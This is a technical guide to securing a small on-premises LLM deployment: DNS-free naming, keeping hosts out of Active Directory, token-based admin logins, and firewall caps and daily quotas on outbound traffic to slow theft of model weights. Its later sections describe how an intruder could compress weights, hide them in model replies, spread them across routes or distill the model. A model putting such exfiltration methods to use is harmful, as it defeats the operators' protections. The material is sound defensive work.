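### Fixed addresses, a hosts file and certificates that match

Without DNS, each machine finds the others through its hosts file, a plain list of addresses and names. The model server's `/etc/hosts` needs four lines:

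```
127.0.0.1    localhost
10.20.10.10  model
10.20.40.10  loghost
10.20.50.10  mirror
```

The `/etc/hosts` file leaves out the harness and the bastion because the model server never contacts them. The line `hosts: files` in `/etc/nsswitch.conf` makes Linux programs look up names only in that file. Without it, a program that looks up an unlisted name may wait about ten seconds for a resolver that never responds, which makes logins and updates seem broken. An intruder with root can edit both files, so the firewall still has to block port 53.

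Certificates need to match as well. A program that connects to `https://mirror/` checks that the certificate contains the name `mirror`, and one that connects to `https://10.20.50.10/` checks for the address. It is easiest to include both:

```
openssl req -new -key mirror.key -subj "/CN=mirror" \
  -addext "subjectAltName=DNS:mirror,IP:10.20.50.10" -out mirror.csr

openssl x509 -req -in mirror.csr -CA ca.crt -CAkey ca.key \
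  -copy_extensions copy -days 365 -out mirror.crt
```

The first command creates a request, and the second signs it with the installation's own certificate authority. Without `-copy_extensions copy`, OpenSSL leaves the name and address out of the finished certificate, and every connection fails with a confusing error.

Employees still reach the harness by name. Their laptops use the office's DNS, which can hold a record pointing `ai.example.org` to 10.20.20.10. The lookup stays on the office side of the firewall. An attacker who changed the record could send employees to a fake page, but their browsers would show a warning unless the attacker also had a valid certificate for the name.

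### What breaks without DNS

Moving a server takes more work without DNS. If the mirror gets a new address, an administrator has to update its certificate, the firewall rules, and the hosts file on every machine that uses it. With DNS, the administrator would change one record instead of editing the hosts files. The firewall rules use addresses and need the same edit either way, so on a network this size DNS would save perhaps ten minutes.

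Some software won't work with a hosts file. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, uses DNS to find its own services. Tracecat, which makes a platform for automating security work, tells customers who install it offline to set up internal DNS before they cut the internet connection. In its architecture for confidential VMs, NVIDIA accepts fixed addresses for testing and early production but expects larger deployments to automate how machines register themselves.

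These systems need a resolver, though they don't need one that forwards queries to the internet. The small program dnsmasq, which the example's test server already runs, can answer for a fixed list of names and refuse everything else:

```
no-resolv
no-hosts
host-record=mirror.ai.internal,10.20.50.10
host-record=loghost.ai.internal,10.20.40.10
log-queries
```

The most important line is `no-resolv`, which stops dnsmasq from reading the addresses of other resolvers and forwarding queries to them. Nobody can register a domain that ends in `.internal`, so these names can't clash with public ones.

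| | Office resolver | Resolver with a fixed list | Hosts files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that isn't on the list | Goes to the internet | dnsmasq refuses and logs it | Fails on the machine, usually with no record |
| Data can leave inside names | Yes | Only if somebody adds forwarding | No |
| After a server moves | Change one record | Change one record | Edit a file on each machine |
| Extra software to patch | None in the zones | One program that every zone can reach | None |

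The log is an advantage of the middle column, for the same reason as on the test server. The main danger is that a colleague adds a forwarding line to make an update work and opens a tunnel for every zone. Running dnsmasq on the mirror guards against this, because the firewall lets the mirror contact only the web proxy and the log host and would block any forwarded query. For six zones, hosts files are probably still the better choice. The resolver becomes worthwhile with about twenty machines, or with the first program that requires it.

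### Joining the office's domain

In Microsoft's Active Directory, servers called domain controllers respond to queries about users, computers and groups. Joining a computer to the domain configures it to trust those responses.

If the administrators join the model server to the office's domain to avoid needing another password, the model server will query a domain controller at each login to check the password and look up the user's groups. If a rule on the model server gives root to members of a group called `ai-admins`, anyone who can add a member to that group or reset a member's password can become root on the model server. Domain administrators can do both without exploiting any flaw.

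The firewall would still allow SSH to the model server only from the bastion. But if the bastion were in the domain too, the same false login would work there. An attacker who controlled the domain could also install software on the two administrators' office computers, as on any Windows computer the domain manages. An attacker who had started with one laptop in accounting could then reach the model server using only permitted connections.

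Joining the domain would also require the firewall to allow connections from the machine to the domain controllers, since a domain member needs them for logins, group lists and usually DNS. A domain controller that forwards DNS lookups would bring back the leak described above.

Attackers routinely target Active Directory, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance describes 17 common techniques and attributes the problem to permissive default settings, support for old protocols and hidden relationships between accounts. Every ordinary user has enough permission to look for weaknesses and exploit them.

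In a technique called Kerberoasting, an attacker uses any user's account to request a ticket for a service. The directory encrypts part of that ticket with a key made from the service account's password, so the attacker can try passwords against it on another computer, where failed guesses don't lock the account. If the harness ran under a domain account with a short password, an attacker could target it this way from any compromised laptop. The agencies recommend passwords of at least 30 characters for such accounts, or accounts whose long passwords the directory changes automatically.

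An attacker who controls the directory has privileged access to every system it manages, and some intruders have kept that access for months or years. An organisation may have to reset every password or rebuild the directory to remove the most determined ones. A model server outside the domain could keep running during that work.

### A group name that controlled the hypervisors

The hypervisors matter more than any single VM, and a flaw in VMware's ESXi shows the risk of joining them to the office's directory. Microsoft's *Ransomware operators exploit ESXi hypervisor vulnerability for mass encryption* (2024) describes the flaw, CVE-2024-37085. An ESXi host that had joined a domain gave full control to every member of a group named "ESX Admins". The group didn't exist by default and ESXi checked only its name, so anyone allowed to create groups in the directory could create it, join it and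 take over the hypervisors. Renaming an existing group also worked, although Microsoft saw no attacker do this.

VMware had publicly documented the default for 14 years, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Several ransomware gangs used it before VMware released a fix.

In an attack on a North American engineering firm, the intruders began with ordinary malware on an office computer. They used a Windows flaw to gain more rights on that computer, stole the logins of two domain administrators and moved to four domain controllers. Then they created the group, added a new user to it and encrypted the hypervisors' storage, which disabled the virtual machines on them. Microsoft's security software stopped the encryption on other computers where it was installed.

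Rapid7 (2024) did not expect attackers to use the flaw to get into a network, because ESXi should not be reachable from the internet, but the flaw made an existing break-in on the office network much worse. The fix removed the special treatment of the group's name, but a hypervisor in a domain still relies on the directory to determine who its administrators are. The example's KVM hosts never had this flaw, but they would depend on the directory in the same way if they joined a domain.

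Attackers can manage without the flaw. The Stack's *Invisible to EDR hackers are gaining deep VMware persistence* cites Mandiant, Google's incident response company, on a group that is good at deceiving staff. The group moved from Active Directory to VMware's management server, turned on SSH on the hypervisors and reset their root passwords. Mandiant adds that security software often can't monitor what happens on a hypervisor. In April 2026, *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026) described intruders who were still targeting this layer.

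A compromised host can also endanger the directory's accounts. Netwrix's *vSphere Active Directory security* found that on ESXi hosts in a domain, any administrator could access login data the host had stored for other users. Netwrix sells directory security products, but the same reasoning applies to any shared login. A domain administrator who types a password into a compromised model server reveals it to the intruder.

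### Local accounts and keys on hardware tokens

In the example, every administrator has a named account on each machine and logs in with an SSH key that depends on a hardware token, a small USB device. This command creates one:

```
ssh-keygen -t ed25519-sk -O verify-required -f ~/.ssh/inference
```

The key file on the laptop is useless without the token, which does the signing. Each login requires the token, its PIN and a touch. On the servers, `PasswordAuthentication no` and `KbdInteractiveAuthentication no` turn off password logins, and `PubkeyAuthOptions verify-required` rejects logins made without the PIN. A fake login page can't collect anything useful, which is why the 2024 guidance recommends phishing-resistant logins for the accounts with the most privileges.

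A token doesn't stop an intruder who controls the administrator's computer. The intruder can't copy the token's key, but can use a session that is already open or wait for the administrator to touch the token again. The two administrators therefore each need a separate, cheap laptop for this work, outside the domain and without email. Microsoft and the six agencies advise keeping administrative work separate from everyday accounts.

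The safest way to use the bastion is as a relay, which needs a few lines in each administrator's SSH settings:

```
Host bastion
  HostName 10.20.60.10

Host model
  HostName 10.20.10.10
  ProxyJump bastion
```

The command `ssh model` then opens an encrypted connection to the bastion and, inside it, a second one from the laptop to the model server. The bastion forwards data it can't read and holds no keys for other machines. Traffic still reaches the firewall from 10.20.60.10, so the firewall rules don't change. On the bastion, `PermitOpen` should list only port 22 on the five machines and the ports of the control pages, so that nobody can forward connections to anything else. Agent forwarding should be off here too.

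A bastion that only relays connections can't record the commands people type. To record them, it has to end the user's connection and open a second one to the target machine, and an intruder on the bastion could then watch or take over every session. For a small team, sending each machine's own record of administrator commands to the log host seems better.

One existing login, by the job that collects alarms from the log host, can't use a token because nobody is present to touch the token when the job runs. The job needs an ordinary key, which the bastion should accept only for a relay to the log host.

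### Hypervisors and management controllers

Each hypervisor has a login that works nowhere else, and administrators open its control page through the bastion. If the GPU server's host has the address 10.20.60.21, the command `ssh -N -L 8443:10.20.60.21:443 bastion` makes the page available at `https://localhost:8443` on the administrator's laptop.

The management controller, the small independent computer inside each server, is more powerful than the hypervisor, because it works even when the main system is off. Several settings deserve attention on the first day:

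- The controller should use only its own network port. Some move to the server's main port if they find no cable in theirs, which could put them on a different network.
- IPMI, an older protocol for remote control, gives a hash of a user's password to anyone who tries to log in as that user. Administrators should turn off IPMI over the network and use the encrypted web page.
- The controller needs a new password and no gateway. NVIDIA says that nothing in its architecture should contact the outside through a management controller.
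- Root on the server can often create accounts on the controller without knowing its password. After an escape from a VM to the host, administrators should therefore check the controller's accounts and firmware before they reinstall anything.

The bastion is a VM on the second server, so when that server fails, nobody can log in remotely to repair it or reach the controllers. Somebody has to go to the machine with a keyboard and a screen. A sealed envelope in a safe should contain a long root password for each machine, usable only at its keyboard, and a spare token for each administrator. The envelope also replaces the help desk, so nobody can reset a password by telephone. Mandiant advises organisations to treat any password reset on a top-level account as a critical incident until they know otherwise.

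### Removing people, finding old accounts and keeping records

Without a directory, when an administrator leaves, a colleague has to remove the account from every device. In the example, that means nine Linux systems (five VMs, two hypervisor hosts, the log host and the firewall), two management controllers and the switches. With a directory, disabling one account would stop new logins on all of them.

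The order in which accounts are deleted matters more than how many there are. Every remote login passes through the bastion, so deleting the account there first and ending its open sessions cuts off remote access in a minute or two. The accounts on other machines can wait until the afternoon, provided someone deletes them then. If the only remaining administrator is on holiday, even deleting the bastion account may take days.

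Forgotten accounts are the more likely problem. A contractor gets a login on the mirror for a week in March, and it's still there two years later. A script on each machine can send its list of accounts and keys to the log host every night, where another script compares them with a signed list of current staff. SSH certificates go further. A machine accepts any key that the organisation's signing key has certified, and each certificate expires:

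```
ssh-keygen -s admin_ca -I amira -n amira -V +12h amira.pub
```

A signed certificate lets Amira log in for twelve hours, after which her access ends without anybody deleting anything. But somebody has to sign a new certificate every working day, and whoever steals the signing key can log in as anyone. For two administrators, the nightly comparison is less trouble.

Access records are also weaker without a directory, which would give auditors one place to see who has access to what and when each person last logged in. With local accounts, this information is spread across nine machines, though the bastion logs every remote login and the log host has the rest. If people shared an account, auditors couldn't tell from these logs who had logged in, so nobody should log in remotely as `root`.

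### Employees' logins

Creating accounts on the harness by hand is impractical for hundreds of employees, but they can log in through the office's login system without the harness joining the domain. With SAML, a standard for single sign-on, the office's login server gives the employee's browser a signed statement of the employee's identity, which the browser passes to the harness. The harness checks the signature against a certificate it already has. The harness never opens a connection to the office network, so the firewall needs no new rule.

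An attacker who controls the login server can forge these statements and use the harness as any employee, but still can't become root on the harness or access the model server. Forging these statements is another of the 17 techniques in the 2024 guidance. The harness's administrator page should not accept SAML logins.

### A small separate directory

Local accounts become impractical as the number of administrators and machines grows. With ten administrators and forty machines, people would skip the chores described above, and neglected local accounts are worse than a well-kept directory. The organisation can run a separate directory for the AI systems, for instance with FreeIPA, a free program for Linux. Administrators can then disable a person's account on every machine in one step, require a second factor and keep a single record of all logins.

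The inference network must not trust the office's directory, because that would give the office's administrators back the control that the separation removed. Even a one-way trust is doubtful, since the 2024 guidance lists techniques for bypassing one.

The new directory would be as valuable a target as the hypervisors. It would need its own zone, a second server in case the first fails, and administrators who log in with tokens. The tool machine should not have access to the directory, because it runs code that nobody has read, and that code shouldn't be able to query a list of users. The hypervisors should keep their local accounts. Otherwise an intruder in the directory could take control of everything, and a broken directory would lock out the people trying to repair it. In the example, which has two administrators, running a directory would be more work than maintaining the nine lists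 of accounts it replaced.

### Clocks and addresses

An office domain usually also sets its computers' clocks. A computer's clock can drift by a second or two a day, so after a month two machines may disagree by a minute. Administrators then can't tell from the logs whether a request from the harness came before or after a strange entry on the model server. Checking certificates and signed update lists also requires the correct date. A machine whose clock has jumped back to 2020 will reject a certificate issued since then as not yet valid.

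In the example, the firewall runs chrony, a time server for Linux, and one more line in its `input` chain lets the physical machines use it:

```
iifname { "admin", "logs" } udp dport 123 accept
```

The VMs get the time from their host's clock through KVM, without sending any packets. A time server doesn't forward its clients' requests as a DNS resolver does, so an intruder can't use it in the same way to send data out of the network.

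The firewall needs a time source. If it uses the office's domain controllers, an intruder who controls them could turn the clocks back and make an expired update list appear valid. With the `maxchange` setting, chrony stops instead of following a large jump. Rose and colleagues recommend a main and a backup source, and a protocol that authenticates them. A GPS receiver on the firewall is a cheap alternative if the server room has a window.

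Most networks assign addresses through DHCP, and the DHCP server's reply usually includes a resolver and a gateway too. Any machine in the same VLAN can send a false reply and redirect other machines' traffic through itself. The example sets every address by hand, so its machines never send DHCP requests. New management controllers and freshly installed systems often have DHCP turned on, so it needs turning off, and IPv6 has a similar mechanism that needs turning off separately.

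DHCP servers keep a history of which machine had which address, and investigators need that history after a break-in. With fixed addresses, a short list of machines, network cards and addresses provides the same record, as long as somebody updates it when a server is replaced. The list also prevents two machines from getting the same address, a mistake that can take an afternoon to find because each machine works about half the time.

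## Limiting how much data can leave

The firewall restricts which connections the model server can use, but not how much data it sends over them. An intruder on the server could hide the weights in replies to the harness and collect them through an employee's stolen session, using only permitted connections. Limiting the server's sending rate makes this slow because a model's weights are far larger than its replies.

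### Large weights and small replies

The time a file takes to leave is its size divided by the rate of the connection:

`time = size / rate`

The 59 GiB of weights in the example are about 5.1 × 10^11 bits. Copying them out takes about 8.5 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, which is faster than most people would respond to an alarm, and about 5.9 days at 1 Mbit/s.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argued that a low enough cap on uploads would stop even an attacker who completely controls the servers from getting the weights out over the network, and that such a cap is much easier to enforce than most defences. Greenblatt put the chance of achieving this cheaply at about 25%. However, the cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimate that OpenAI produces about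 1 TB of text a day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB, so a cap alone would delay a thief by roughly one day.

An office is in a much better position. If 200 employees each make 20 requests a day, and each request needs two model calls of 500 output tokens each, the model produces four million tokens a day, or 16 MB of text at 4 bytes a token. At that rate, copying the weights out would take almost 11 years.

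### How much the replies really need

Real traffic is larger than the text because llama.cpp streams its replies, sending each token in a separate message. The field names, IDs and packet headers around a token add roughly 250 bytes. At the 217 tokens a second that Senges measured, replies therefore use:

`217 × (4 + 250) × 8 ≈ 441,000 bits per second`

This is under 0.5 Mbit/s, and about 98% of it is packaging. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would leave plenty of room for one reply at a time.

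The cap has to rise with more users, but more slowly than the number of requests. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) tested the same model on an Nvidia H200, a data centre card. The card produced only 21 times as many tokens with 128 requests at once as with one. The table multiplies those measurements by the 254 bytes per token and roughly doubles the result to get a cap.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second in total | Traffic | Cap | Time for 59 GiB to leave |
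|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 0.4 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s | 5.9 days |
| 4 | 488 | 1.0 Mbit/s | 2 Mbit/s | 2.9 days |
| 8 | 792 | 1.6 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 35 hours |
| 32 | 1,888 | 3.8 Mbit/s | 8 Mbit/s | 18 hours |
| 128 | 3,968 | 8.1 Mbit/s | 16 Mbit/s | 9 hours |

The example's model server handles four requests at once, so 2 Mbit/s is a sensible starting limit. Its card and software differ from Signal65's, so an administrator should measure traffic during a busy hour before choosing a final limit.

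The harness can also request whole replies instead of streamed ones, which cuts the traffic for one reply to about 7 kbit/s. Employees then wait two or three seconds for a 500-token answer. Tool calls never need streaming, since nobody reads them as they arrive.

An image generator would need a much higher cap. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) put one image at 1.5 MB, 50 times the size of the ten pages of text they assume for a user's daily total. They suggest running image and voice generators on separate machines, so that the server holding the language model's weights sends only text.

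### A speed limit and a daily total

The cap has to be outside the model server's VM, because an intruder with root there could remove it. The virtual switch on the host is one possible place, but an escape to the host would defeat that too. The example therefore puts it on the central firewall, which all traffic from the model zone to other zones has to cross. These lines go in the existing `zones` table, with the two rules at the top of the `forward` chain:

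```
quota model_day { over 2000 mbytes }

iifname "model" limit rate over 250 kbytes/second burst 1000 kbytes drop
iifname "model" quota name "model_day" drop
```

The rules have to come before the line that accepts packets from open connections, or the model server's replies would never reach the cap.

The first rule allows 250 kB a second, or about 2 Mbit/s. Unused allowance builds up to 1,000 kB, so a short burst gets through. After that, the firewall drops packets until the sender slows down.

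The second rule blocks all traffic from the model zone after it has sent about 2 GB in a day, and a timer on the firewall resets the count at midnight by running `nft reset quota inet zones model_day`. The limit is twice the expected daily use of four million streamed tokens, which come to about 1 GB. Copying the weights out at 2 GB a day would take about a month, compared with 2.9 days under the speed limit alone. The daily limit is more useful than the speed limit because a speed limit has to allow for an office's busiest minute, and an office is idle most of the time.

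A strict total can also stop everyone's work on an unusually busy day. An alarm at 1.5 GB gives an administrator time to find out what is happening and raise the limit if the traffic is genuine.

While the model server downloads 63 GB of new weights from the mirror, it sends back small packets to confirm what it has received, and these count towards both limits. They can stretch the download to more than an hour and use up half the day's allowance. The administrator should raise both limits for the evening of the download and restore them afterwards.

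The firewall's byte count can help detect a leak even when traffic stays under the cap. The harness records how many tokens it receives, and each should account for about 254 bytes. If it recorded four million tokens but the firewall counted 1.9 GB, nearly half the data was something else. An intruder can keep the two counts consistent by hiding data in the wording of the replies, but that is slower, and somebody may notice the odd wording.

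### Compression, parallel routes and patience

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest match from a short list of typical groups, which reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After they retrained it on a billion tokens, the compressed model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

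Their results for larger models are less clear. Qwen2-7B, which was retrained much less, fell from 70.5% to 61.2% when compressed to 2.26 bits per weight. The paper's most striking figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, but this is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and nobody tested how well the resulting model worked.

Compression would help a thief less in the example, because gpt-oss-120b already uses only about 4.3 bits per weight. If it could also be compressed to 1.15 bits, which the paper didn't test, the thief would have to copy out 17 GB instead of 63 GB. At 2 GB a day, that would take a little over eight days instead of a month.

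An intruder can get around a cap that covers only one route by sending data over others. The model server also sends log records, requests to the mirror and replies to administrators' SSH sessions. If each of these had its own 2 Mbit/s limit, an intruder could use them all at once, so the rules above count all traffic from the model zone.

The cap on the model zone doesn't protect other copies of the weights, such as the one on the mirror, which can reach the internet through the web proxy. This matters little for a public model, but an administrator should copy private weights to the model server through the bastion and keep them off the mirror. Large providers have the same problem with every server they add. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model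 before anyone can respond.

A patient attacker can simply wait, unless somebody is looking. Brown and colleagues express this as a formula, in which *p* is the chance of detection on any day and *T* is the number of days:

`chance of success = (1 − p)^T`

If *p* is 10%, a three-day theft succeeds 73% of the time and a 30-day theft only 4%. At the 0.1% that the paper assumes, the 30-day theft succeeds 97% of the time. If nobody reads the system's alarms, a cap therefore does very little to protect the model, unless it delays the theft until the model is out of date.

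Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect weights hidden in a model's output text. A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the system records the seed, a separate trusted server can rerun the model with the same prompt and seed and check whether it picks the same tokens. Small rounding differences between runs still let an attacker hide some data, but in tests on a 30-billion-parameter model this was less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model over a connection that carries 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

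Checking a reply is several times faster than writing it, because the server can process all its tokens at once. The check still requires a second graphics card with its own copy of the weights, and Senges says Synacktiv's card costs about €9,000. That seems reasonable for a company that sells access to a secret model, but not for an office that runs a free one.

### What Anthropic and RAND do about valuable weights

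Anthropic introduced speed limits of this kind in May 2025. The company's *Activating ASL3 protections* calls them "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and lists them among more than 100 measures against the theft of weights. Anthropic's systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would have great difficulty finishing the theft before anyone noticed. To set the limits, it had to learn how data left its systems, and it found that this made intrusions easier to detect.

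The limits were still in place in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic said that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The report also lists network segmentation and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. Anthropic designed these protections against criminals and corporate spies, and says they do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown attacks.

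According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the next report lists ten controls, including the speed limits, but hides caveats on six of them without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the limits are or how many exceptions they have.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND, is the most thorough public guidance. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and hardening the interfaces through which people use the model. It also defines five security levels, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable states. Rinberg and colleagues summarise the third level as one that should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the fourth as one that should stop most ordinary operations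 by leading state agencies. They see their own method as a step from the third level to the fourth.

Few offices need the upper levels, but the advice about copies applies to any private model. Each backup or forgotten test server that holds the weights also needs a cap on outbound data.

Brown and colleagues also suggest hiding a mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training in their tests, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. It could later show which server a stolen copy came from, but it doesn't prevent theft.

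### Secrets small enough to pass under the cap

Because gpt-oss-120b is public, the valuable data in the example are the prompts, the documents and any private version of the model. A bandwidth cap protects these poorly, since at 1 Mbit/s a confidential 30 kB document leaves in a quarter of a second and 10 MB of prompts in 80 seconds. Even DNS lookups, a far slower route, would be fast enough for a document. Only the rules about where the machines may connect help here. RAND raises the same concern about AI companies' research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

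A thief may need to steal only a small part of a private model. Many organisations train a public model further with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate file. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a typical size of 10 to 200 MB for this file. A thief who steals it can download the rest of the model legally. At 1 Mbit/s, a 100 MB file takes about 13 minutes to send. Merging the changes into the full weights doesn't help much, because a thief with access to the server can subtract the public weights and send only the difference.

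Lowering the daily total doesn't stop this, because a 100 MB file fits even within a total of 200 MB. A lower speed limit helps more. If the harness stops streaming, four replies at once need about 16 kbit/s, and log records at a kilobyte a second need another 8 kbit/s. The administrator could therefore set the limit at 50 kbit/s. A 100 MB file would then take about four and a half hours to send, or longer if employees were using the model at the same time.

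Compressing the replies would allow an even lower speed limit. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* reports that a language model can shrink typical chat replies to 18% of their size, and to 9% with extra training for each topic. If a system's normal traffic needs a limit of 1 GB a day, compressing it to 9% would allow a limit low enough that stealing a 100 MB file would take about a day instead of 2.4 hours. That delay is small for the work involved, because the machine that receives the replies has to run the same compression model to read them.

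A thief may be able to copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 or more conversations and the copy improves on tasks the company considers high-risk. At 1,000 tokens each, the example's model server could generate 10,000 answers in about 13 hours. Spread over two weeks, those answers would add less than 200 MB a day to the streamed traffic, and each would look like an ordinary reply.

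Anthropic tries to make such answers less useful by summarising the model's reasoning before customers see it. In its tests, this clearly reduced what a copy learned about programming and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The harness in the example can leave out the reasoning and show employees only the final answer.

It can also limit each employee's requests, which the firewall can't do because all requests reach it from the same caller. Collecting 10,000 answers in two weeks takes more than 700 requests a day, while an ordinary employee makes 20. A limit of 100 a day would rarely affect ordinary employees and would make the copying take more than three months, unless the thief had several employees' logins.
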